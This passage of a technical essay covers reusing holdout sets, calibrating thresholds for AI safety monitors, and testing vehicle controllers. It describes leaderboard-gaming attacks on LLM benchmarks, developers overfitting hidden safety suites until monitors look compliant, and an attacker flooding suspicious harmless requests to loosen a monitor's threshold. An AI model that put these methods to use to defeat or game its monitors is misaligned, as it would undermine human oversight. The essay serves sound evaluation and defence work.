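The chance that the holdout average is off by more than $\tau$ on a given question is then at most $6e^{-\tau^2 n}$. With 500 cases and a tolerance of five percentage points, the budget is one and the bound is 1.7, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 1,900 cases, which gives a budget of four.

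The experiment worked with less noise than the proof requires, so the proof is conservative. But the budget is still a real constraint because, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out, the analyst learns something about the holdout set from each hypothesis that overfits. Thresholdout therefore suits a developer who does most of the tuning on the calibration set and seldom overfits to it.

### The Ladder

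A competition leaderboard is easier to keep accurate, because it only has to be right about the best entry so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this to avoid the $\sqrt{k}$ factor. Its algorithm compares each new entry's score with the best score so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the competitor learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

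With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve about 100 times at most, however many entries people submit. This limits how much they can learn about the hidden labels. The error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

so it grows very slowly with the number of entries $k$.

A second version sets the margin automatically to $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference between the new entry and the current best. If two monitor settings disagree on 5% of 500 prompts, the margin is about one percentage point, or five prompts. Blum and Hardt call this version's significance test a heuristic because it does not account for adaptivity or the number of comparisons.

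They tested the Ladder against an attack in which someone submits random guesses at the hidden labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 500 labels, exact scores and 500 random guesses, the vote would appear about 71% accurate, although its true accuracy is 50%. In their simulation with 4,000 labels, a leaderboard with nearly exact scores became badly wrong, while the Ladder was only slightly off. The Ladder also produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard on 1,785 real entries to a machine-learning contest on Kaggle.

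A competitor who uses several accounts weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of cases the Ladder needs for its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts the competitor holds. A similar problem arises when several teams tune against one safety suite and share their results.

The Ladder also requires a single measure of what is best. A safety suite may report misses for each kind of harm as well as false positives, and people will weigh these differently. Allouah and Duchi proved that if users can weight the criteria as they like, the $\sqrt{k}$ scaling returns once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of $\log k$. With a fixed number of criteria, the scaling is still only $\log k$.

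They then attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending some prompts to one model and the rest to another. The attacker used majority vote to combine the rules that seemed to help into a final system. With one kind of feedback, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. With the other, the attacker saw the submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final system came first on the reused prompts but not on held-out ones.

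| Benchmark | Overall records only | Scores on every task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100.0% |

The final system never ranked first on the held-out prompts. But the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 deliberately uninformative submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

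### What reuse did to real benchmarks

For ordinary development, the best-known evidence comes from rebuilt test sets like the new ImageNet one, on which models scored lower but kept their ranking. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on 2,000 new images, and the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one (1.1 on ImageNet), so here too the drop looks more like distribution shift than overfitting.

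Recht and colleagues also built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs. The sets differed in how readily human labellers had recognised the images, and average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. But their results don't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

Kaggle competitions avoid most of the shift because the organisers usually split one pool of cases in two, using one part for the public ranking during the contest and the other for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

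Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce a limited range of models. The image classifiers also made many of the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck to inflate the score of the one selected.

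Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random configurations and picked the best one twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller set of paraphrase questions. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same configuration in nearly half the runs. When they tested the chosen configurations on Recht and colleagues' new images, the advantage of choosing on the test set could not be distinguished from noise.

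The inflation was close to uniform across models, so the rankings hardly changed. The rebuilt test sets could not rule out this kind of overfitting, although a tenth of a point is far too little to explain the drops on CIFAR-10. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they say so. They acknowledge that random search is a weak test because it doesn't use earlier results to choose what to try next. They also acknowledge that they measured one search at a time, not years of accumulated reuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also cites a large reanalysis in which overfitting from this kind of tuning was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe.

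Stable rankings are reassuring for someone choosing between models, but a safety requirement sets an absolute limit. If tuning makes every monitor's miss rate look one percentage point lower than it is, the best monitor still ranks first, but a monitor that misses 2.5% of attacks passes a 2% limit.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting can distort rankings too, if some competitors do more of it than others. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

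To measure the advantage of submitting several versions, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them. The simulated gains are less useful because the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

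LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. They also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They said any company could test private versions under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

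The overlap shows that the 17-point gap could easily be luck, but a company that publishes only its best result gains from that luck. The identical copies had 95% intervals of roughly ±21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for models with more votes, which have narrower intervals.

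LMArena's best argument is that new votes correct the error. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Rerunning a fixed safety suite doesn't correct the error, because the same prompts give the same inflated result every time.

Singh and colleagues also showed that training on similar data can greatly raise a model's score on a fixed test. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, is not representative of the live site. This is a fair objection to claims about the Arena, but many safety suites are built much like ArenaHard.

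### A suite of 500 prompts, checked every week

Suppose a developer draws 500 harmful prompts at random from the requests it wants to block, and tests a monitor on them every week while adjusting the monitor's settings. A setting passes if the monitor misses none of the prompts. The developer wants 95% confidence that no setting with a true miss rate above some limit will pass.

SparseValidate, a second method from Dwork and colleagues, suggests how to calculate that limit. It returns only a yes or no to each question and has a budget for answers that reveal a problem. For every sequence of results the developer might have received so far, there is one setting it would test next. If there are $N$ such settings in all, the developer could in principle have listed them before the first check, and can correct for them like any fixed list. The limit $p$ then satisfies

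$$(1-p)^{500} = \frac{0.05}{N}.$$

| What the developer learns | $N$ | Limit that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a single check | 1 | 0.6% |
| Pass or fail for up to 52 weeks, stopping at the first pass | 52 | 1.4% |
| Pass or fail for up to 13 weeks, retiring the suite at the third failure | 377 | 1.8% |
| Pass or fail for up to 52 weeks, retiring the suite at the third failure | 23,478 | 2.6% |
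| Exact number of misses for 52 weeks | about $501^{51}$ | 47% |

A developer who stops at the first pass needs no larger statistical correction than one who tests 52 settings fixed in advance, because the only possible history before the first pass is a run of failures. The 47% is a worst case that few real developers would approach, but it shows how quickly the guarantee disappears when developers see exact counts.

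These guarantees hold only if the people doing the tuning learn nothing else about the hidden prompts. For tuning, they need a separate calibration set that they can read and reuse freely. Someone else should run the hidden suite and withhold the prompts, individual scores, number of misses and breakdown by type of harm.

The person running the suite should log every check, including those on settings that the developer later drops, because nobody can work out $N$ without a complete log. Each entry should record the exact setting and model version, the version of the suite, the result, who saw it and what they changed afterwards. The pass mark and the retirement rule should go into the log before the first check. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena's operators permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

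If the test prompts stay secret, the developer may not learn about a serious flaw that a missed prompt reveals. The person running the suite should hand over such a prompt, and the developer should then stop using the whole suite as a held-out test. Replacing only the missed prompts would make the suite easier. If a monitor misses 15 of the 500 prompts and the developer swaps those 15 for new ones, the same monitor will miss about 0.45 of the new prompts on average, so its measured miss rate will fall from 3% to 0.09% without any improvement.

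The developer should therefore replace the suite when it reaches the planned date or number of failures, or as soon as anyone doing the tuning has seen its prompts. A new 500-prompt suite every week would take 26,000 prompts a year, while one every quarter would take 2,000. Running the final setting on both the old suite and the new one gives a rough check on overfitting. If the setting misses 5 of the 500 old prompts and 15 of the 500 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. To make sure the gap doesn't come from a difference between the two sets of prompts, the developer can write both sets together and randomly choose which prompts to save for the new suite.

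For a limit of 2%, the 13-week plan in the table is good enough, but even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass without a miss only 61% of the time. A developer who wants to allow a few misses needs a larger suite.

### Small suites, rare failures and attackers

The mild results on image benchmarks may not carry over to a suite like this one, partly because of its size. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, choosing on the test set inflated scores about ten times as much on the small paraphrase set as on CIFAR-10, though noisier training also contributed to the difference.

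Reusing a test set distorts the score more when failures are rare. A classifier with 72% accuracy makes 2,800 mistakes on the 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, so a few lucky images hardly affect its score. A monitor that misses 2% of 500 prompts makes only ten mistakes. In one afternoon, a developer could read all ten, add a line to the monitor's instructions for each, and bring the measured miss rate to zero while barely changing the true rate.

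Rewording or retraining a monitor leaves far more room to overfit a reused test set than moving one threshold does. An AI agent that reads every miss and makes hundreds of revisions also adapts to the test set far more than the random search that Fregonara and colleagues tested. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that when prompt tuning reuses benchmark examples, the system that developers end up reporting depends on those examples.

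Thresholdout, the Ladder and the table above all depend on the cases met in use coming from the same source as the test cases. Attackers break this assumption by adapting their prompts to the classifier. Some guardrail models do much worse on newly written prompts, which suggests that image benchmarks are a poor guide to this problem. A suite written in March contains none of the jailbreaks that people start sharing in June. When the developer replaces it, the new suite should include recent attacks, even though this makes its results harder to compare with the old ones.

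## Choosing a monitor threshold with a statistical guarantee

Some statistical methods use labelled cases to choose a setting and guarantee a limit on its error rate, whereas a hidden test suite checks a setting the developer has already chosen. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tried two of these methods on monitors that read a model's output while the model is still writing.

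### One threshold for a whole conversation

After each step (a token, a line of reasoning or a reply), a separate model scores how likely the output so far is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where this score falls below the threshold. The false alarm risk is the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step, and the missed detection risk is the chance that an unsafe sequence never triggers one. Whether a sequence triggers an alarm depends only on its lowest score, so the developer can calibrate one threshold for sequences with many steps.

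| Dataset | What counts as unsafe | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | a wrong answer to a maths problem | a model trained to judge steps of reasoning |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | a successful attack | Llama Guard, a general-purpose model that classifies content as safe or unsafe |
| FineHarm | a harmful answer | a small model trained on this dataset |

The team compared its monitor with two versions of the e-valuator, which trains a separate estimator for every step and tests whether the evidence of a failure is strong enough to raise an alarm. On MATH, the team's single-threshold monitor caught about as many wrong answers as the more cautious e-valuator and raised the alarm earlier, roughly halfway through the answer. The other e-valuator caught more wrong answers under strict false alarm limits, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on answers from a small Mistral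 model.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm, but fewer than 80% on the red-teaming conversations. The team also tried using the model's own confidence in its least certain token as the score, which requires no separate judge. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of Mistral's wrong maths answers, compared with over 90% for the trained judge.

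Even a 5% limit on false alarms would be far too loose for rare harms. If ten in a million conversations are harmful, that limit allows about 50,000 false alarms. A developer could support a 0.05% limit by testing the monitor on about 6,000 harmless conversations and getting no false alarms, but these experiments don't show how much harm a monitor would still catch at that setting.

### Control on average

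The first of the two methods comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Suppose that a developer has $n$ harmful transcripts for calibration, and that a higher value of $\lambda$ makes the monitor stricter. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of those transcripts that the monitor misses. The method chooses the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

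where $\alpha$ is the limit on the miss rate. With $m$ misses, the left side is $(m+1)/(n+1)$, so the method in effect adds one more transcript and counts it as a miss. That extra transcript stands for the next one the monitor will meet. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and assuming the worst about it keeps the expected miss rate at or below $\alpha$.

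The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so any particular set may give a threshold that does worse than the guaranteed limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of missed pixels in images of gut polyps to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

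The method also requires that making the setting stricter never increases the loss on any case, a condition called monotonicity. A threshold on a fixed score satisfies this, because a transcript that the monitor flags at one setting stays flagged at every stricter one. The condition can fail if the agent reacts to being blocked. A stricter monitor might stop a harmless command and lead the agent to try a harmful one that gets through. Without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

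One repair is to replace each case's loss with its highest loss at the chosen setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the monitor much too strict. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss. Correcting the average gives a lower estimate of the risk, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples.

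### Testing every candidate

A developer who wants confidence in the particular threshold chosen can use the approach that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learn then Test*. For each candidate setting, the developer starts from the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit, and keeps the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. The p-value is the largest chance of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true. For misses, which either happen or don't, it is

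$$p = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le m\big),$$

the probability of $m$ or fewer misses in $n$ cases when the true miss rate is exactly $\alpha$.

With $N$ candidates and a permitted 5% chance of error, the developer can require $p \le 0.05/N$ for each. This is the Bonferroni correction, used earlier in the example of fifty wordings. The developer can then be 95% confident that all the settings that pass meet the safety requirement, and can pick the one with the fewest false alarms, even using the same data.

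Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction when the candidates have a natural order. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the developer must fix the order before looking at the calibration data. For a monitor, the sequence would start with a threshold that flags everything and move to less strict thresholds one step at a time. The developer tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The developer can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

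Schirmer and colleagues' second method calculates an upper confidence bound on the risk at each candidate threshold and chooses the least strict threshold whose bound meets the limit. When there is only one threshold to set, this gives the same answer as fixed-sequence testing with the same bound.

### A thousand harmful transcripts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful transcripts and wants a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound, which uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1, requires

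$$\frac{m}{1000} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \le 0.05.$$

The square root is 0.0387, which allows 11 misses. The exact binomial test allows 38, because a setting with a true miss rate of 5% produces 38 or fewer misses only 4.3% of the time, and 39 or fewer 6.0% of the time. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Schirmer and colleagues use, allows 35 misses and also works for losses that take any value between 0 and 1.

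| Method | Kind of guarantee | Misses allowed in 1,000 | Misses allowed in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 95% confidence | 11 | cannot pass |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 95% confidence | 35 | 0 |
| Exact binomial | 95% confidence | 38 | 1 |
| Conformal risk control | on average | 49 | 4 |

With 100 transcripts, the square-root term in Hoeffding's bound rises to 0.122, so the bound can't support a 5% limit even if the monitor misses nothing. Supporting that limit with no misses takes at least 600 transcripts with Hoeffding's bound, but only 59 with the exact test.

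Conformal risk control allows the most misses because its guarantee is weaker. With 1,000 transcripts and continuous scores, its threshold has a true miss rate above 5% about 48% of the time, though usually by less than a percentage point. With 100 transcripts, the true rate is above 8% about 9% of the time. Meeting a requirement of 95% confidence therefore takes one of the other methods.

A loose bound causes more false alarms. In the earlier bell-curve model, with harmful and harmless scores three standard deviations apart, Hoeffding's bound allows a threshold that misses 11 of 1,000 calibration transcripts, and that threshold flags about 23% of harmless ones. A tighter bound allows 38 misses, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 11%. Both give the same 95% guarantee, so there is no reason to use Hoeffding's bound for a simple count of misses.

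Because thresholds have a natural order, fixed-sequence testing can be used, and it allows 38 misses however many thresholds the developer lists. Fifty wordings of a monitor's instructions have no such order, so the developer would need the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the limit to 29.

### Two thresholds tuned together

In a two-stage cascade, the developer has to choose a threshold for each stage. With 20 possible values per stage, there are 400 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction allows 26 misses per pair. Fixed-sequence testing still allows 38. The developer might order the pairs from strictest to least strict, test each by counting the complete cascade's misses, and stop at the first pair that fails.

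Calibrating one threshold and then adding the other is a mistake. If the first stage alone misses 38 transcripts and the second lets through another 40, the cascade misses 78, or 7.8%. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on AI-written medical summaries. Its system flags a sentence in the patient's records if one score indicates that the sentence is important and another indicates that the summary omits it. The target was to miss at most 15% of true omissions. When the team calibrated only the importance threshold and then added the other, the system missed 19% to 50% on five datasets. When they calibrated both together over 441 pairs of thresholds, it missed 2% to 10%.

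The guarantee made more work for reviewers. The jointly calibrated system showed them 1.08 to 2.5 times as many sentences as the best pair found without a guarantee, partly because fixed-sequence testing follows a single path and may stop before it reaches a good pair.

Developers can also test several requirements at once. Suppose the cascade must miss at most 5% of harmful transcripts and flag at most 1% of harmless ones. A pair passes if it has at most 38 misses in 1,000 harmful transcripts and at most 83 false alarms in 10,000 harmless ones. The second limit needs no extra correction, just as the requirement to pass at every temperature needed none.

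But the sequence can no longer start with a pair that flags everything, because that pair immediately fails the false alarm test. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using separate data to find a promising order. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) extends Learn then Test to a harder version of the problem, in which the developer also wants the setting that does best on another measure, such as the amount of computation used.

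### What the guarantee assumes

All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If only the mix changes, for example because more users write in French, the developer can give French transcripts more weight. This works when the developer knows the new mix and the calibration set contains enough French transcripts. Reweighting can't account for a new jailbreak that doesn't appear in the calibration set.

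Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for arbitrary shifts. It adds to the limit the sum of the distances, each from 0 to 1, between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's. With 1,000 calibration cases, a distance of just 0.001 for each adds 100 percentage points to the limit, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The labels must be correct too. If the labels and the monitor miss the same harmful transcripts, the measured miss rate will be too low, as when Anthropic measured a monitor against a stronger classifier. Bedi and colleagues tested a similar problem by adding errors to the labels for unsupported statements. Their 15% limit on the rate of documents with an undetected unsupported statement held on one dataset even when the labels omitted a fifth of these statements. When the label errors matched the scoring model's mistakes, the rate rose to 16–17% on two datasets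 and 27% on a third. This is a reason not to label calibration data with a model closely related to the monitor.

The third assumption is that the developer fixed the list of candidates beforehand. If the developer reads the misses and adds a new wording, the correction no longer covers it, for the same reason that a reused holdout set stops being independent. A new calibration set solves this. (Control engineers use scenario bounds for a related problem, in which the sampled cases determine the design itself.)

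### Limits that no method can meet

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that can withhold an answer when a score suggests it is unreliable. If the error rate over all answers is $\mu$ and the limit for released answers is $\alpha$, the system may have to withhold a large share of them, whatever method sets the threshold. Suppose it releases a share $r$. At most $\alpha r$ of all answers can then be released errors, and at best every withheld answer is wrong, so

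$$\mu \le \alpha r + (1 - r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1 - r \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For example, a model with an error rate of 24% at finding names in news text must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% error limit. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions. In AmPermBench, 142 of 253 attempted actions were unsafe, so even a monitor that blocked only unsafe actions would have to block 54% of all attempts to keep the unsafe share of the allowed actions to 5%. A monitor that also blocked some safe actions would have to block more.

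Kotte admits that the algebra is elementary, but it gives developers a quick check before they spend time on calibration. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, and a tighter method based on betting certified 80. In most of the other cases, a better bound would not have helped, because the models made too many errors or the scores didn't identify the errors well.

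Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. These were severe tests because the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so meeting the limit would have required withholding at least a third of the answers.

### What a good score does and does not establish

Developers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows why a high AUROC isn't enough to justify an alarm. Gao froze the monitors, thresholds and rules before each final evaluation, then asked which of three claims the results supported:

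- **The activations contain useful information.** The monitor must rank new cases well.
- **The monitor adds something.** It must also beat a strong alternative that reads the same visible text.
- **The alarm works.** The developer must also have set the threshold on independent cases and found acceptable error rates on enough new ones.

The table gives results for activation monitors. In the first two rows, the monitor also reads the text.

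| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at the 5% false alarm setting | Detected at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent following planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Failed tasks in a web browser | 0.874 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

None of the four supported the third claim. The first two supported the second claim, and the other two supported only the first claim. Gao required 80% detection at both settings. That pass mark is arbitrary, and 72% would be valuable for some uses. But the monitor in the third row detected none of 38 cases at the 5% setting, which would make it useless for almost any purpose. Another version of that monitor, with its threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% false alarms on the test cases. Gao calculates that a gap this large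 would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same source.

The browser-task monitor had no valid threshold because its calibration set contained only 23 independent groups of safe cases. Supporting a 5% false alarm limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such groups, and a 5% miss limit likewise requires 59 harmful transcripts.

The number of cases depends on whether the developer counts each step or each conversation as one case. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, 40% of safe ten-step conversations will trigger at least one false alarm. The share could be as low as 5% if the errors tend to occur in the same conversations, or as high as 50% if no conversation has more than one. With independent errors, an agent that has twenty such conversations a day would almost certainly trigger a false alarm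 every day. A developer who measures only the per-step rate can't tell what share of conversations will trigger an alarm, however many steps the test includes.

The false alarm limit should apply to the unit of work that a false alarm disrupts. If an alarm stops an agent's whole task, that unit is the task, and the developer needs independent tasks for calibration. A thousand steps from 50 tasks count as 50 cases, too few to support a 5% limit. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case in the test with planted instructions, to represent a system that retries. A product that makes only one attempt would need a separate calibration.

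### Adjusting the threshold after release

Online methods keep changing the setting as results come in, so they don't need the future to resemble the calibration set. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one to control an agent. Weaker models score how far each possible action departs from a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent subtracts a penalty for that departure, multiplied by $\lambda$, from its own score for the action, then picks the action with the highest total. After each action, the system updates $\lambda$:

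$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of harm, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The same rule works for a monitor's strictness. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss makes the monitor stricter by 0.0095, and each harmful case it catches makes it less strict by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out 19 catches. Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

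$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

If strictness can rise by at most 1, the average miss rate is at most 15% after 1,000 harmful cases and 6% after 10,000. It approaches 5% in the long run, even if attackers choose the cases. The guarantee holds only if some setting is strict enough to prevent the harm, a condition Overman and Bayati call "eventually safe". A monitor that can flag everything meets this condition, but an agent meets it only if its default action is safe. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched the targets.

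The rule limits only the long-run average, so the 50 misses allowed in 1,000 cases could all come in a row. It also becomes less strict whenever nothing goes wrong, so it will eventually let some harm through. That may be acceptable for minor coding mistakes, but not for help with a biological weapon.

Delayed labels make this worse. If reviewers report the first miss only after 1,000 harmful cases, and the system counts every case as caught until then, strictness falls by 0.5, half its range in this example. Missing labels bias the result permanently. If reviewers find only one miss in five and the system counts the rest as catches, it will hold the recorded miss rate at 5% while the true rate is 25%.

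Kotte proves a related impossibility result for systems that learn whether an answer was right only after releasing it. If conditions can change in any way, no such system can release answers and still guarantee a limit on their error rate at all times, because it gets no feedback on the answers it withholds. Kotte's trial of online adjustment is weaker evidence, because the printed update rule responds to errors by lowering the score needed for release, which would let more answers through. A monitor with feedback on every answer, including withheld ones, stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers.

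Developers who monitor conversations usually review the flagged ones and read almost none of the rest. An online rule that treated unreviewed conversations as harmless would record no misses and keep loosening the threshold. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would remove this bias, but when harm is rare, the sample will usually contain no harmful ones.

Online adjustment is therefore better suited to controlling false alarms. Reviewers can label every alarm within about a day, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so the developer can measure the false alarm rate accurately. But an attacker could send many harmless requests that look suspicious, causing false alarms until the system raised its threshold. The developer can guard against this by setting a maximum threshold in advance and checking its miss rate on a separate set of harmful transcripts.

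## Tuning vehicle controllers against written requirements

Calibration depends on a sample of cases, which may leave out the ones that matter. Control engineers usually have a simulator of the machine, so they can instead write the requirement as a formula and have a program search for inputs that violate it. Two models from the car industry are standard tests for such programs. One is of a four-speed automatic transmission that responds to the throttle and brake, and the other is of an engine controller that keeps the air-fuel ratio near its target.

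### Measuring how close a run came

Engineers write these requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. A transmission requirement in Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues' *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) sets limits on the car's speed $v$ and the engine's speed $\omega$. With limits of 120 km/h and 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm) over the first 20 seconds, it becomes

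$$\Box_{[0,20]}\big((v < 120) \wedge (\omega < 4750)\big).$$

The box means "at every moment in this interval", and $\wedge$ means "and". A diamond, $\Diamond$, means "at some moment in this interval".

Pass or fail alone doesn't show how close a run is to meeting a requirement, so STL also assigns each run a robustness value that can guide a search program. The value is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size measures how far the run is from the boundary between the two. For "$v < 120$" at one moment, the value is $120 - v$. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their values. For "always", it is the smallest value in the interval, and for "at some moment", it is the largest.

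Here is an invented run, sampled every five seconds:

| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Margin | Engine speed (rpm) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 1,000 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 48 | 72 | 4,200 | 550 |
| 10 | 81 | 39 | 3,900 | 850 |
| 15 | 103 | 17 | 4,560 | 190 |
| 20 | 114 | 6 | 4,100 | 650 |

The robustness value is the smallest margin, 6, but this compares kilometres per hour with revolutions per minute. Relative to its limit, engine speed came closer to a violation (190 of 4,750, or 4%) than vehicle speed did (6 of 120, or 5%). Dividing each margin by its limit gives a robustness value of 0.04, from the engine. The choice of units never changes whether a run passes, but it can change which half of the requirement a search tries to break.

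### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for an input that makes the robustness value negative. If $U$ is the set of permitted inputs, $M(u)$ is the simulated run for input $u$, and $\rho$ is the robustness value for the requirement $\varphi$, the program tries to solve

$$\min_{u \in U} \rho(\varphi, M(u)).$$

Breach and S-TaLiRo, two well-known toolboxes for finding inputs that make a controller violate a requirement, only need to be able to run the simulator. Breach builds an input from a few numbers, such as the throttle position at set times, simulates the run and calculates its robustness value. An optimiser then picks new numbers to try to lower that value. If opening the throttle further at ten seconds cuts the value from 6 to 2, the optimiser will probably try opening it further still.

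In 2002, Ford published a challenge problem of this kind. The task was to determine whether a transmission could shift from second gear to first and back again under constant driving conditions, when such shifts would be unnecessary. Researchers wrote the requirement as a formula and solved the problem with S-TaLiRo.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results of a yearly competition between falsification tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations the successful attempts needed. ForeSee builds on Breach, and Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose inputs, while GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to suggest them.

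| Requirement | Random inputs | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 7 (52) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Air-fuel error below 0.7% from 11 s to 50 s | 10 (25) | 10 (1) | 10 (9) | not run | 10 (1) |

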